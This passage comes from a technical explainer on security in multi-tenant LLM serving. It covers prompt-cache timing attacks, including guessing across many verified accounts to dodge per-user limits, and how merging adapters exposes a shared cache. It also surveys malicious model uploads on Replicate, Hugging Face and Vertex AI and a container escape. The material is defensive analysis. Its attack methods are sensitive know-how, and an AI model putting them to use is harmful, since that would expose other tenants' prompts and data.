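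Mirage's guarantee holds only if the platform marks the right beginnings as sensitive and all the attacker's guesses count towards the same beginning. Yan and Zhang recommend treating whole private services as sensitive by default, so that a missed keyword doesn't matter. Mirage also keeps a separate count for each verified user, so an attacker with 100 verified accounts could make 100 guesses without a delay. That might be enough when there are only a few hundred plausible answers.

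Salted keys are the safest starting point because they don't depend on recognising secrets or attackers. Mirage looks promising for platforms that need to keep sharing, but it is only a few weeks old, and its developers ran all the published tests.

### What merging changes about the cache

With separate adapters, tenants usually can't reuse each other's cached prompts anyway. An adapter for tenant $i$ that changes the calculation of the keys gives

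$$k_i = (W_K + B_iA_i)\,x$$

and another tenant's adapter gives a different result for the same text. Even an adapter that leaves this matrix alone usually changes the input to later layers, and with it their keys and values. Reusing one adapter's cache with another would therefore give wrong numbers. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how the server includes the adapter's identity in the cache key to keep them apart.

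This rule is meant to keep answers correct, but it also blocks the timing attack between tenants with different private adapters. It does not protect tenants who use the same adapter or who send requests to the base model.

Merging removes this separation. Every tenant's request runs on the same weights, so a cached prompt is valid for all tenants, and any of them can probe the same cache. This conclusion is based on how the cache works, not on a timing experiment with merged models. An operator who replaces separate adapters with one merged model should turn on salted keys at the same time. The operator also has to clear the cache when installing a new merge, because the cached values were computed with the old weights.

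The separation that adapters provide may not last, because developers want to regain the lost speed. Kliukovkin found nine systems, all from 2025 and 2026, that try to reuse cached prompts across adapters, mainly for teams of AI agents that read the same long document with different adapters. Some split the cache into a large part from the base model and a small part for each adapter. Others train adapters in a special form that keeps the base model's cache valid. Nearly all either give approximate answers or require retraining, and most production software doesn't support them yet. A platform that adopts one would reopen the timing leak between tenants unless it salts the shared part of the cache.

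### When a customer's model attacks the platform

Many model files can contain program code as well as the numbers discussed so far, and a platform that loads a customer's file may run that code. The harm can then reach well beyond the tenants who use that model, whichever arrangement the platform has chosen.

Researchers have shown this on several large platforms. Replicate, which runs customers' models for them, uses a packaging format called Cog. The cloud security firm Wiz describes in *The risk in malicious AI models* how it uploaded a malicious Cog model and used it to run its own code on Replicate's servers. The Hacker News' *Replicate AI Service* (2024) quotes Wiz as saying the flaw would have exposed the prompts and results of all the platform's customers.

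According to Replicate's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, the platform was vulnerable even though it ran each model in a container, restricted which parts of the network the model could reach, and let only a separate trusted program communicate with the rest of the platform. Running models in separate containers therefore doesn't guarantee that customers are isolated from each other if the containers share a network.

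Wiz found a similar risk at Hugging Face, whose shared system for running models accepted files in the "pickle" format. Such a file can contain code that may give an attacker access to other customers' models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft*.

An attacker can sometimes deliver a malicious model through another customer's upload. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw in Google's software for uploading models to its Vertex AI service. The software gave the customer's storage area a predictable name and didn't check who owned it. An attacker with no access to the victim's project could create that storage area first, intercept the victim's model and replace it with a malicious one. Google has fixed the flaw.

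Containers can also fail to keep tenants apart. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson, 2025) presented a flaw that let anyone who controlled a container's contents read the host machine's files. It affected many cloud providers, and Replicate was again one of the case studies. On a machine that serves several tenants, such a flaw defeats the separation that a tenant with their own model is paying for. Tenants with very sensitive data may therefore need their own hardware as well.

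These flaws don't depend on merging, but merging affects which machine is at risk. The machine that performs the merge opens every component file, and it may hold all the private components and the finished model. Merging writes only numbers to the new file, so code hidden in a component can run during the merge but isn't passed on with the merged weights. The platform should accept only file formats that can't contain code, and run the merge on a machine with no network access and no other customers' files.
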